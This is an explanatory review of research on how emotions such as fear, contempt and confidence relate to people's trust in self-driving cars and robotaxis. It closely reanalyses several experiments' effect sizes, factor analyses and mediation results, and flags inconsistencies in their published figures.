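# Emotion and trust in automated driving: how anxiety, contempt and confidence relate to willingness to rely on self-driving cars

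## Trust, reliance and emotion: the ideas needed

Self-driving cars drive without human supervision, at least within set conditions. Companies already hire them out as robotaxis in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Whether people get into one depends partly on trust. Researchers have mostly treated trust in machines as a judgement about reliability, but a growing share of their work deals with emotion, including how the fear, contempt or confidence people feel towards the car relates to their willingness to let it drive.

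A woman in Atlanta is waiting for her first robotaxi. She has looked up the record of Waymo, the American company that runs it. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. She also knows that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body funded by American insurers, has examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 68% for crashes that a person would typically report to the police. She believes both figures, but she is afraid when the car pulls up with nobody at the wheel.

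She is invented, but the combination is plausible. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, explained much the same statistics to his newspaper's readers and still found "something quite unnerving" about a vehicle that does not react to shouting. Other people know the numbers and feel no such unease. Marc Hyden had written about vehicle policy for years before his first ride, in Orlando, which he calls "overwhelmingly positive" in R Street Institute's *The robots are here. One safely drove me around the block*. Two anecdotes cannot show how common either reaction is, but they suggest that people who know the safety record can still feel differently about the cars.

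### Supervising, standing by and riding

SAE International, an engineering body, publishes a scale of driving automation. At Level 2, called driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment. General Motors and Ford both sell such systems. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system drives without constant supervision in specified conditions, but somebody must sit in the driver's seat and take over when the system signals. Such cars are very rare, according to IIHS. Self-driving cars begin at Level 4, where the system does all the driving under certain conditions with no human supervision, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A Level 5 car would drive itself in all conditions, but none exists yet.

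Relying on the vehicle therefore means supervising it at Level 2, being ready to take over at Level 3 and riding as a passenger at Level 4. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with a man who fell asleep in a robotaxi on the way home from a party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. His nap took up firefighters' time, but a driver who fell asleep while using driver assistance could kill someone.

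Supervising automation can also be hard. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, put 30 young men in a driving simulator. With automation on, they braked for obstacles about a second later than when they drove themselves, whether or not they had to monitor it. Robotaxi passengers don't have to supervise the car, but they also have no brake pedal. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China, one of whom described "a sense of helplessness" at being unable to step in if something went wrong. Applying findings about trust in driver assistance to robotaxis therefore requires care.

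### Trust, willingness and reliance

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation involving uncertainty and vulnerability. Later researchers still quote this definition. Someone watching robotaxis from a café window does not need to trust them, because she does not depend on them for anything.

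Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, using a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The woman in Atlanta believes that Waymo's cars crash less than people do. In her case, trust is the attitude, willingness to ride is the intention, and reliance is the behaviour of getting in and letting the car drive.

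Trust, willingness to use a self-driving car and actual behaviour do not always go together. The users Deng and He interviewed first tried robotaxis largely because the rides were cheap, because acquaintances recommended them or out of curiosity, reasons that don't require much trust. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, surveyed 202 people online about cars' driving styles, cabins and screens. The more clearly respondents thought these features matched their intended styles, the more willing they were to use such a car, but the survey found no direct link between this match and trust. Trust can also be a poor predictor of behaviour. In the simulator experiment by Tang and colleagues, trust scores from before the drive did not reliably predict how participants' monitoring and braking changed between the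 two automated conditions, although a study of 30 people could easily miss a moderate link.

Trust also varies within one person. The psychologists Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed a model with three layers in 2015, and Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, build on it:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which she brings to any machine.
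- Learned trust comes from what she knows of a particular system, above all from using it. One of Deng and He's interviewees, with more than 100 rides behind him, had at first worried that the car might lose power or signal, and relaxed when it kept not happening.
- Situational trust belongs to the moment. Another interviewee trusted robotaxis more in sunshine, since she expected rain to impair the cameras and sensors.

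People who trust others do not necessarily trust machines. Among the young men Tang and colleagues tested, those who trusted other people more had less initial trust in the automation (a correlation of −0.42).

People can trust a system too much or too little, and calibration is the match between their trust and what the system can do. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground because its crew kept relying on an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned. For undertrust, they describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Undertrust can have causes other than fear. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames the slow adoption of self-driving cars on people's illusion that they drive better than average.

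Well-calibrated trust also changes with the conditions, a property Lee and See call specificity. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Turnbull notes that passengers in Atlanta have reported being stranded after a Waymo drove into floodwater. The woman's fear may be excessive in dry weather but sensible during a flash flood.

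### Describing the feeling

There are two common ways to describe what a passenger feels. One places every feeling on two scales: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to stirred up. Boredom, for example, is unpleasant and calm, while delight is pleasant and stirred up. Instruments can measure the bodily side of arousal, because excitement speeds up the heart and sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, but these measurements can't distinguish a thrilled passenger from a terrified one.

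The other way is to ask about discrete emotions, such as fear, contempt or gratitude, by name. This takes longer (the questionnaire that Avetisyan and colleagues used has 19 words), but it separates feelings that the scales do not. Fear and anger get nearly the same scores on the scales because both are unpleasant and stirred up. Contempt is usually calmer, but a researcher who recorded only valence would group it with fear as "negative feeling".

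Fear and contempt probably relate to trust differently. Fear is a response to danger, and a person can fear something she thinks well of, as nervous flyers do with airliners. Contempt includes a low opinion of its object, so a person who holds a car in contempt probably can't trust it much. The two might also respond to different remedies. Uneventful rides give a frightened passenger evidence against the danger, but a contemptuous passenger can attribute them to easy roads. One of Deng and He's interviewees complained that the programmers behind robotaxis "may not even hold a driver's license". Deng and He class this as a source of fear, but it could just as well be the beginning of contempt, and a safe trip would not answer the complaint.

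It also matters whether people are feeling an emotion or predicting one. The woman at the kerb has a felt emotion. If a researcher had shown her a film of a robotaxi the week before and asked how she would feel inside it, she would have described an anticipated emotion, a forecast that might be wrong. It can be unclear which of the two an experiment measured. Avetisyan and colleagues showed 70 people films of self-driving cars on a desktop screen. In their summary they call the ratings anticipated emotions, but in their description of the method they say participants rated how much they experienced each emotion during each drive. A participant may have felt real unease at the film or guessed at what a passenger would feel, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

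### How feeling could shape trust

Lee and See argue that feeling is central to trust, partly on the basis of gambling experiments by the neuroscientist Antoine Bechara and colleagues. Healthy players' skin reacted before they made risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain reasoned normally but lacked these reactions, and they played much worse. Gambling is very different from riding in a self-driving car, but the experiments make it plausible that a feeling can precede a judgement and influence it.

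Three theories describe how emotion affects trust. One is affect as information, which Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in 1983. It holds that people answer hard questions by consulting their present mood, even if something unrelated caused it. In their best-known experiment, people telephoned on sunny days reported more satisfaction with their lives than people telephoned on rainy days, and the difference faded when the interviewer first mentioned the weather. But Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found almost no effect of weather in a 2013 study of more than a million Americans. *Scared to Trust?* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2020) applies the theory to cars. A person who is tense when she meets a new driving system may mistake the tension for a sign that the system is untrustworthy. If that is right, tension from a bad day at work should also lower her trust, but less so once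 she recognises where it came from.

Joseph Forgas's 1995 affect infusion model is mainly about when mood influences judgement. The influence is strongest when people have to form a judgement from incomplete information, and weakest when they can recall an opinion they already hold. First-time passengers should therefore be the most susceptible. This fits an earlier finding that Kraus and colleagues cite, in which emotional states affected trust in an automated system most strongly at the start and less with repeated use.

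The affect heuristic, which Paul Slovic and colleagues described around 2000, is a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by their feeling about the thing itself, rather than by a passing mood. Someone with a bad impression of robotaxis therefore tends to judge them both risky and useless. Safety statistics may do little to change that judgment unless they also change the impression.

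### Which comes first

All of these theories treat feeling as a cause of trust, but trust could also affect feeling. A passenger who already distrusts the car expects a failure, watches for signs of one and grows tense, while a passenger who trusts it relaxes. Lee and See's account allows for this, since it holds that emotions change with the machine's performance and signal that trust has been betrayed. They also call trust an affective response. If so, ratings of trust and of feeling "secure" partly measure the same thing, and they will correlate regardless of whether either one causes the other.

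A link between an emotion and trust can have three causal explanations: the feeling causes the trust, the trust causes the feeling, or both follow from what the car does. Deng and He report an incident from one of their own robotaxi rides. The first author noticed that the car was driving abnormally slowly, panicked, and could see no emergency button. The first author eventually reached customer service through a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. If the first author trusted robotaxis less from then on, all three explanations would fit.

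The panic may have lowered the researcher's trust. If so, calming passengers without changing the car's behaviour should raise their trust. Or the researcher may already have doubted the system, so that the odd speed looked like a malfunction and caused the panic. In that case, calming passengers would not change their trust, and the way to reduce their fear would be to give them reasons to trust the car before the ride. Or the slow driving may have caused the panic and the loss of trust separately. Fear and distrust would then be correlated across good and bad rides, but much less so among people who had all seen the car do the same thing.

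The readings can also combine, as when bad driving causes fear and the fear then lowers trust. Researchers call this mediation, and a questionnaire filled in once is poor evidence for it. Similarly, Pan and colleagues' survey data were compatible with a sense of control leading to trust, but could not rule out the reverse. Taking the measurements at different times helps. Kraus and colleagues recorded anxiety before a simulated drive and trust after it, so trust formed during the drive cannot have caused the anxiety, though earlier distrust could still have influenced both.

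## Which emotions go with low and high trust

People who distrust a self-driving car may be mostly afraid of it, mostly contemptuous or simply less happy, and knowing which is useful even if we don't know whether fear causes distrust. In *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles*, Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) compared 19 emotions in an online experiment. About half the participants watched a self-driving car crash, and the others watched near misses. Those who saw the crash trusted the car less, and they rated all 14 negative emotions higher and all five positive ones lower. The two groups differed most in fear and least in happiness.

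### Where the 19 words come from

The words fall into four families:

- Positive: confident, secure, grateful, happy, respectful
- Anxious: nervous, anxious, confused, afraid, freaked out
- Hostile: disdainful, scornful, contemptuous, hostile, resentful
- Lonely or shamed: lonely, isolated, ashamed, humiliated

The 19 emotion words and their four families were not chosen with cars in mind, but come from a 2018 study of pop-up messages that ask users to update their software, by Ross Buck, a professor of communication and psychology at the University of Connecticut, and colleagues. Fagan (2017), who worked on the study, describes it in *Emotionally and Socially Aware Approaches to Understanding and Changing Users’ Cybersecurity Behavior*. The team asked 400 people to imagine such a message appearing while they relaxed online and while they worked on something urgent, and to rate how strongly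 they would feel each of 45 emotions in each situation. The emotions fell into the four families based on these ratings, and the 19 words are roughly the five that best represented each family, without "abandoned".

The team found the families by factor analysis, a technique that looks for ratings that rise and fall together. Suppose that people who give "nervous" a high rating usually give "afraid" a high one too, while their ratings of "scornful" could be anything. Factor analysis would then assign "nervous" and "afraid" to one factor and "scornful" to another. Mathematically, it treats each rating as a weighted sum of a few unseen quantities, plus an error peculiar to that word:

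rating = (loading₁ × factor₁) + (loading₂ × factor₂) + … + error

The weights, or loadings, usually lie between −1 and 1, and a word belongs to the factor on which it has the largest loading. Factors don't measure how strong a feeling is. If each person rated "scornful" and "contemptuous" either both 1 or both 2, the two words would still form a factor. Researchers choose a label for each factor by looking at the words in it.

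Theodore Jensen, Buck and others then used the 19 words to study trust in a machine. *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019), a report to the US Air Force, includes their manuscript, which appeared in a journal in 2020. The team showed 163 people a video about an imaginary drone that helps police catch human traffickers, and asked how they would feel operating it. Some versions mentioned the drone's occasional faults, its safeguards or both, but this made no detectable difference to the emotions. The same four factors emerged, except that "ashamed" and "humiliated" now rose and fell with the hostile words instead of the lonely ones. "Contemptuous" had a loading of 0.85 on the hostility factor, which means that the factor accounted for about 72% (0.85 squared) of the word's variation.

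In the drone study, positive feelings correlated most strongly with trust. Their correlation with belief in the drone's ability was 0.48, compared with −0.30 for anxiety, −0.28 for loneliness and −0.26 for hostility. But hardly anyone expected to feel hostile (the average rating was 1.62 out of 7), and such uniformly low ratings limit how strongly hostility could correlate with trust. The study is therefore weak evidence about hostility towards a machine that has just failed badly.

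Khan and Buck also report an experiment on emotions that people actually felt. In a laboratory, 57 people played a video game in which they flew a drone with unreliable warnings. Positive feelings again went with higher trust, and hostility and loneliness with lower trust. However, the questionnaire tied the feelings to the machine's performance. One item was "I felt happy because the system functioned well", so anyone who agreed with it was also saying that the system worked.

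The positive words may overlap with trust even without such wording. In another of the Connecticut drone experiments, 296 people rated 44 emotions, including "trusting". "Trusting" fell into the same factor as "happy", "grateful" and "secure", whereas "afraid" fell into another. The 44 words also included "angry" and "disgusted", which the list of 19 lacks. Ratings of "angry" varied with ratings of "nervous", not "scornful", so ratings of contempt can't substitute for ratings of anger.

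### Measuring trust in one situation

Avetisian and colleagues measured dispositional, learned and situational trust separately. For situational trust, they used a questionnaire that Holthausen, Walker and colleagues developed in *Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (STS-AD)* (2020). Holthausen explains in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* that a new scale was needed because researchers had been using general measures of trust, although different things influence different types of trust.

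The scale has six items, which participants answer from 1 to 7. They cover:

- trust in the car
- the car's performance
- doing things other than driving
- risk
- the car's judgement
- the car's reaction

Performance, judgement and reaction all concern what the car did. People who have just watched a self-driving car crash will probably rate it lower on all three, whatever their general attitude to relying on such cars. Some of the fall in "trust" after a crash may therefore reflect only their awareness of the crash, without any change in that attitude.

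### The experiment

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Of 121 who took part, 105 remained after the researchers had screened out nonsensical responses. All had American driving licences, and their average age was 37. A random draw decided which version of the survey each person saw. It went as follows:

1. Participants rated their dispositional trust, and then the 19 emotions towards self-driving cars in general.
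2. They read a paragraph about self-driving cars. One group read that these cars had 9.1 crashes per million miles, against 4.1 for human drivers (an old figure even then, and Waymo's cars now crash less often than people do). The other group read that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. Everyone then rated their learned trust.
3. They watched a video with a researcher's narration. The first group saw a car fail to detect an overturned lorry and hit it. The second saw eight short recordings of cars coping with danger, such as another vehicle cutting into their lane.
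4. They rated the 19 emotions again, and then their situational trust.

The paragraph made no detectable difference to learned trust (F = 0.63). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and chance alone produces values around 1. Avetisian and colleagues suggest the paragraph was too general, since it did not describe how any car performed. It may also have been too mild, because the negative version added that the injuries were less serious. In the 2025 laboratory study, nearly the same paragraphs, followed by a video on the same theme, did shift learned trust.

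After participants watched the video of the crash or the near misses, situational trust was much lower in the crash group (F = 19.7). All 19 emotions also differed between the groups, although none had differed at the start.

### Fear separates the groups most

Cohen's d, a measure of effect size, makes the emotions easier to compare. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread within the groups. The average for "afraid" was 5.57 in the crash group and 3.64 in the near-miss group. Dividing the difference of 1.93 by the standard deviation of about 1.63 gives a d of 1.18. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random member of the crash group would be more afraid than a random member of the near-miss group about 80% of the time. For "confident", where d was 0.55, the near-miss member would be more confident about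 65% of the time.

It is also possible to calculate d from F and the sizes of the two groups:

d = √F × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The paper does not give the group sizes, but the averages fit groups of 51 and 55. For example, the crash group's average for "disdainful" was 4.353, which is 222 divided by 51. These sizes add up to 106 people instead of 105, and the degrees of freedom printed beside each trust result also imply 106. The extra person hardly matters. The second square root is then 0.194. For "afraid", F was 37.06, and √37.06 × 0.194 is again 1.18.

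| Emotion | Crash group, average | Near-miss group, average | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| Freaked out | 5.5 | 4.1 | 0.92 |
| Contemptuous | 4.8 | 3.3 | 0.88 |
| Confused | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.81 |
| Scornful | 4.7 | 3.2 | 0.81 |
| Resentful | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.79 |
| Nervous | 5.7 | 4.4 | 0.75 |
| Hostile | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.72 |
| Disdainful | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.68 |
| Grateful | 4.0 | 5.2 | 0.66 |
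| Anxious | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.65 |
| Ashamed | 4.8 | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| Secure | 3.8 | 4.9 | 0.61 |
| Confident | 4.0 | 5.1 | 0.55 |
| Isolated | 4.6 | 3.6 | 0.46 |
| Respectful | 4.1 | 5.9 (misprint) | 0.43 |
| Humiliated | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.42 |
| Lonely | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.41 |
| Happy | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.40 |

The two ways of calculating d agree for every word except "respectful". The printed average of 5.915 and its standard deviation would give an F of about 34 and a d of about 1.13, the second largest after fear. But the reported F is 4.96, which gives a d of 0.43. The printed average must be wrong, because 55 whole-number ratings cannot average 5.915. An average of about 5 would fit the reported F.

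Fear and contempt separated the groups more than confidence did. Because the groups are small, each d has a margin of error of about 0.4 in either direction. The difference between fear and confidence is probably real, but the difference between contempt and confidence could be due to chance. Testing 19 emotions also makes it more likely that some will differ between the groups by chance. After a strict correction that divides the usual 5% threshold by 19, 13 of the group differences remain significant, but those for "confident" and "happy" do not.

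The drone study had the opposite ranking, with positive feelings most closely related to trust. The two results are not strictly comparable, since one study reports correlations and the other compares groups. They may also differ because a crash gives people a reason to feel fear and to blame someone, and nobody in the drone study saw the machine fail. Participants there had little reason to feel fear or contempt, so they differed mainly in how good they felt about the drone.

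Nervousness was the strongest feeling in the crash group, at 5.7, but other emotions better indicated which video a person had seen. The near-miss group's averages for "nervous" (4.4) and "anxious" were also above the midpoint of the scale, even though these people had just watched cars handle everything correctly. This may be because all eight recordings showed danger, and a quiet trip to the shops might have left people calmer. It may also be that many people are nervous about self-driving cars even when they trust them. In either case, a nervous passenger does not necessarily distrust the car, though a frightened or contemptuous one is more likely to.

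### Did trust change the emotions?

Avetisian and colleagues' experiment shows that watching a crash, rather than a series of near misses, changes both trust and emotion. It doesn't show whether either change caused the other, so it can't support their conclusion that higher trust increased positive emotions and reduced negative ones. They call their groups "low trust" and "high trust", but they formed them by showing half the participants a crash, not by selecting people according to how much they trusted the cars. The "low trust" group must have included some people who still trusted them.

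Comparing people who had watched the same video would have been more informative. The researchers had the data for this, but the paper reports no correlations between trust and individual emotions within either group.

The crash had a larger effect on fear (d = 1.18) than on situational trust (d = 0.86, calculated from F = 19.7). If it had frightened people only by lowering their trust, fear should have changed less than trust did, because trust does not predict fear perfectly. The larger change in fear suggests that the crash frightened at least some people directly. This is weak evidence, given the margins of error, and an imprecise trust scale would also make the change in trust look smaller than it was.

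The paragraph about crash rates could have been a better test, since it might have changed people's trust without showing them anything frightening. But it did not change their trust, and they did not rate their emotions again until after the video. The crash group had also read the negative paragraph, so it may have contributed to the differences in emotion.

### Which feelings rise and fall together

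Avetisian and colleagues ran a separate factor analysis for each group. After the crash video, the emotions formed four factors: hostility (which they call "Resentfully Aversion"), positive feelings, fear and loneliness. After the near-miss video there were only three, because "lonely" and "isolated" loaded on the hostility factor, at 0.73 and 0.76, about as high as "contemptuous".

This could be a finding about trust. When a car fails, perhaps people distinguish between feeling abandoned by it and despising it, a distinction they don't need when it succeeds. Avetisian and colleagues lean towards a similar reading, suggesting that the crash drew out more distinct negative emotions.

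The ratings from the start of the survey are evidence against it. The two groups had read and watched the same things by then, yet their factors already differed. Among people who would later see the crash, 12 of the 14 negative words formed a single factor. Among the others, the same 12 words split into two factors, with "disdainful" and "scornful" in the same factor as "afraid". Because the groups were random, this difference was almost certainly noise. About 50 people are too few for a reliable factor analysis of 19 words, so the merging of loneliness with hostility could be noise as well.

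The evidence that fear is separate from contempt is stronger. People who expect to feel afraid of a machine do not always expect to despise it. This separation appeared in both groups after the videos, and also in the pop-up study and the drone study with the same 19 words.

The paper's tables of loadings are more reliable than its text, which swaps two labels. In describing the near-miss group, Avetisian and colleagues apply the name "Happily Acceptance" to nervous, anxious, confused, afraid and freaked out, and "Nervously Fear" to the five positive words. Both this error and the impossible average for "respectful" remain in the version published in the conference proceedings.

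### How carefully people answered

People who had just watched cars avoid eight accidents rated "humiliated" 4.0 out of 7 on average, though it is hard to see what could have humiliated them. Their average across seven words (five hostile ones, plus "ashamed" and "humiliated") was 3.4. In the drone study, which recruited from the same website and used the same seven words, the average was 1.6, and in the 2025 laboratory study the averages after error-free driving were between 1.4 and 1.8. The positive ratings are also odd, since people who had just watched a car crash into a lorry rated their happiness at 4.1 on average.

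Some participants may not have been paying attention. Random clicking on a seven-point scale produces an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The crash group's ratings of happiness were close to this (average 4.1, standard deviation 2.2), as were the near-miss group's ratings of humiliation (4.0 and 2.3). This doesn't prove that anyone clicked at random, because a sharply divided group could produce the same figures. People may also have chosen the middle of the scale for words they rarely use, such as "disdainful". The drone study's checks were stricter than those of Avetisian and colleagues, who removed 16 of 121 people. Its researchers asked participants to describe the scenario in their own words and dropped those who had misunderstood it, and in all they removed 37 of 200.

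Careless answers might also explain why loneliness merged with hostility in the near-miss group. An attentive person who has watched a car drive well has little reason to feel either and rates both low, while someone who rates everything high rates both high. A mixture of these participants would make the two ratings correlate even if the feelings are unrelated.

Random clicking pulls both groups' averages towards 4, the midpoint of the scale, so it would have shrunk the differences between the groups, not created them. If a third of each group had clicked at random, the observed gap in fear of 1.9 points would mean a gap of about 2.9 points among everyone else. Random clicking also could not have pushed the near-miss group's average nervousness above the midpoint, though a habit of giving everything a high rating could have. The averages for shame, humiliation and hostility are the least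 trustworthy numbers in the study, and they do not show that people who trust self-driving cars commonly feel humiliated by them.

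## How emotions connect a car's performance to trust in it

Bad driving lowers people's trust in a self-driving car and leaves them more afraid and less confident. Those feelings may account for some of the lost trust, and the rest may come directly from having seen the car fail. Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate the two parts. In a 2025 laboratory study by Avetisyan and colleagues, confidence accounted for 47% of the effect of performance on trust, anxiety for 18% and hostility for 11%. These percentages are uncertain because the study could not show that the feelings changed before trust did.

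### Two robotaxi rides

The researchers recruited 75 people by university email and paid them $20 each. They dropped five because of problems with the body sensors and analysed the results of the other 70. Participants were aged 18 to 60, but the average age was 25, so the results mostly describe young adults.

Participants were randomly assigned to three groups that received different information about self-driving cars beforehand. One group read a paragraph about crash rates, nearly identical to the one in the 2022 online experiment, and watched a video about the cars' weaknesses. Another read the paragraph about human error and watched a video about the cars' safety benefits. A control group received no information. Everyone then answered ten questions measuring learned trust.

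Participants then watched recordings of two real robotaxi rides, in random order. In one, the car could not get through roadworks, the remote support team gave wrong guidance, and the passenger got no clear explanation. In the other, the car drove smoothly throughout. After each recording, participants rated their situational trust, how risky the drive seemed, and the 19 emotions.

Everyone watched both recorded rides, so each person's reactions to one could be compared with their reactions to the other. This removes much of the noise from some people being more trusting than others, but it may also exaggerate the difference, since anyone who sees the smooth ride after the failed one will naturally compare them. The researchers also describe the smooth ride as quiet, spacious and faster than expected, so some of the good feeling may have come from comfort rather than from the absence of errors.

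### How prior information faded

The information initially affected learned trust, which was highest in the group told about safety benefits, lowest in the group told about crashes, and in between in the control group (F = 24.9). Differences between the groups accounted for about 43% of the variation in learned trust, a large effect for a short text and a video.

Once people had watched the car drive, the difference nearly disappeared. Situational trust averaged 5.35 in the reassured group and 5.12 in the warned group after the smooth ride, and 3.49 and 3.22 after the failed ride. The information made a difference of about a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from chance, whereas error-free driving raised trust by 1.85 points on the seven-point scale. Ratings of risk followed the same pattern (F = 0.59 for the information and 81.3 for the driving).

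Avetisyan and colleagues conclude that trust may depend more on experience than on prior beliefs. This is plausible, but they may overstate how completely the effect of the information faded. With about 23 people in each group, the quarter-point gap has a margin of error of roughly half a point either way. The questions on learned trust were also about self-driving cars in general, while the later ones were about the ride people had just seen. A participant could think that one ride went well and still believe that such cars crash too often, but the researchers did not ask about the cars in general again.

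Another problem is that the main regression held learned trust constant even though the information had just changed it, which would hide any effect of the information that passed through learned trust. Even if watching a drive does matter far more than what people have heard, someone deciding whether to take her first ride has no drive to judge by.

### The steps of the analysis

The 19 words formed the same four factors as in the drone study, again with "ashamed" and "humiliated" among the hostile words. Avetisyan and colleagues call the factors hostility, confidence (the five positive words), anxiety and loneliness. They ran a separate mediation analysis for each factor. The steps are easiest to follow for hostility, because its main published figures fit together:

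1. Find the total effect of performance on trust. Trust was 1.85 points higher after the error-free ride.
2. Find the path from performance to the emotion. Hostility was 1.64 points lower after the error-free ride.
3. Find the path from the emotion to trust with performance held fixed. Comparing ratings of the same ride, each extra point of hostility went with 0.13 points less trust.
4. Multiply the two paths to get the indirect effect, the part that passes through hostility: −1.64 × −0.13 = 0.21.
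5. Subtract the indirect effect from the total to get the direct effect: 1.85 − 0.21 = 1.64. (It is a coincidence that this matches the figure in step 2.)
6. Divide the indirect effect by the total to get the share mediated: 0.21 / 1.85 = 11%.

In *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, Chetty and Imai (2025) define the direct effect as a treatment's effect when the mediator is held constant. Here, it is how much more people would trust the car after a smooth ride than after a failed one if the smooth ride left them just as hostile.

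The table gives the results for all four factors. Its first two columns are simple averages over the three information groups.

| Emotion factor | Average after errors | Average without errors | Trust per extra point of emotion | Indirect effect | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 3.1 | 5.1 | +0.52 | 0.87 | 46.7% |
| Anxiety | 4.4 | 3.0 | −0.24 | 0.31 | 17.7% |
| Hostility | 3.3 | 1.6 | −0.13 | 0.21 | 11.3% |
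| Loneliness | 2.9 | 2.3 | +0.09 | 0.01 | 0.7% |

Confidence mediated 47% of the effect of the car's performance on trust (0.87 / 1.85; 95% confidence interval 36% to 58%). Hostility's share is of borderline significance (p = 0.051), and loneliness mediated almost none of the effect. Hostility changed more between the rides than anxiety did, but its share is smaller because a point of anxiety went with nearly twice as much lost trust as a point of hostility.

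The shares sum to 76%, but this is not emotion's total share of the effect, because they come from separate models and the emotions overlap. If every point gained in confidence meant a point lost in anxiety, the two would measure a single feeling. If that feeling carried 40% of the effect, the confidence and anxiety models would each give 40%, and adding them would count the same 40% twice. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, explains that a mediator in a model picks up the effects of any correlated mediators left out of it. A model containing all four factors would have estimated a separate share for each, though imprecisely with 70 people.

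### Figures that do not fit

The published numbers for confidence are inconsistent. The coefficient from confidence to trust is 0.87 in the paper's text but 0.52 in its table. The text seems to repeat the indirect effect, 0.87, by mistake. The table's coefficient doesn't fit either, because 2.03 (the unrounded rise in confidence) × 0.52 is 1.06. In a simple linear model, multiplying the paths should give the same indirect effect as subtracting the direct effect from the total. Both methods give 0.3565 in a worked example in *Causal Inference Approach to Mediation*. If the indirect effect were 1.06, confidence's share would be 57% instead of 47%. If it is 0.87, the coefficient should be about 0.43.

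The loneliness figures have a similar problem. Multiplying the paths gives −0.05, but the paper reports +0.01. The effect is tiny in either case.

The text and the table also disagree on two values of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that is high when people answer the words in a factor consistently. The text gives 0.833 for anxiety and 0.599 for loneliness, and the table gives the reverse. Inconsistent ratings usually make an emotion's mediated share look too small, so if anxiety had the lower value, its real share could be well above 18%. However, the published loadings imply an alpha of about 0.8 for both factors, so 0.599 may be wrong whichever factor it was meant for.

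None of these slips changes the order of the four emotions. They are a reason not to quote confidence's share to a decimal place.

### Did the feeling come first?

The same people watched both recordings in random order, so the difference between the recordings caused the differences in emotion and trust. But the researchers did not control how confident participants felt. They only observed that people who felt more confident about a ride also trusted the car more. *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation* describes this path, from mediator (confidence) to outcome (trust), as "necessarily correlational".

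People rated emotion and trust together after each ride, so the timing of the ratings doesn't show which changed first. Avetisyan and colleagues assume that emotion did, but trust could have changed first.

Mediation analysis provides little evidence about which variable influences which, because reversing the order of the variables can produce a similar result. *Trait mindfulness and competitive-race flow in swimmers*, a study of 280 swimmers, tested a model in which mindfulness improved attention, which then helped swimmers become absorbed in a race. The indirect effect was 0.127. When the researchers made absorption the mediator and attention the outcome, it was 0.138.

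A rough calculation suggests that the car study would behave in the same way. To reverse the path between confidence and trust, its coefficient has to be multiplied by the ratio of their variances. Among people rating the same ride, the standard deviation was about 1.20 for confidence and 0.79 for trust:

0.43 × (1.20² / 0.79²) ≈ 0.99

Error-free driving raised trust by 1.85 points, so the indirect effect through trust would be about 1.83, or 90% of the 2.03-point rise in confidence. This estimate ignores the repeated measurements and the control variables. A researcher starting from the opposite theory could have reported that trust mediates most of the effect of performance on confidence. But the large share isn't evidence that trust affects confidence rather than the reverse.

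Something else, such as how a person judges the drive, could also cause both the emotions and the trust. If two people watch the car get stuck at roadworks, one may think the layout would have confused anybody, while the other thinks the car should not be on the road. The first will probably feel more confident and trust the car more, even if feelings don't influence trust. The researchers asked how reliable and safe each drive seemed, but their list of control variables does not include those ratings.

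Researchers could check whether discomfort usually rises before trust falls by measuring both repeatedly during a drive. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) had 31 people take two simulated self-driving trips of 11 to 12 minutes. Participants squeezed a lever throughout to show their discomfort, and rated their trust 17 times in all, after events such as a lorry overtaking unexpectedly. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) describes a simulator study in which participants rated their trust every 25 seconds. Even if discomfort does rise first, an event such as the lorry overtaking might cause both changes, with discomfort changing sooner.

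### Confidence and trust as nearly the same answer

Some of the positive words, especially "confident" and "secure", mean nearly the same thing as trust. Other researchers also ask about confidence and trust together. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when a car should speak to its passengers, for example, has people rate whether they "felt confident" in the car's decisions about when to speak, just before rating whether those decisions were reliable and trustworthy.

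Such overlap could inflate the share of mediation attributed to confidence. If a study asked people twice whether they trust the car and treated the first answer as a mediator of the second, it would find strong mediation where there was none, because performance would change the first answer and the first answer would predict the second.

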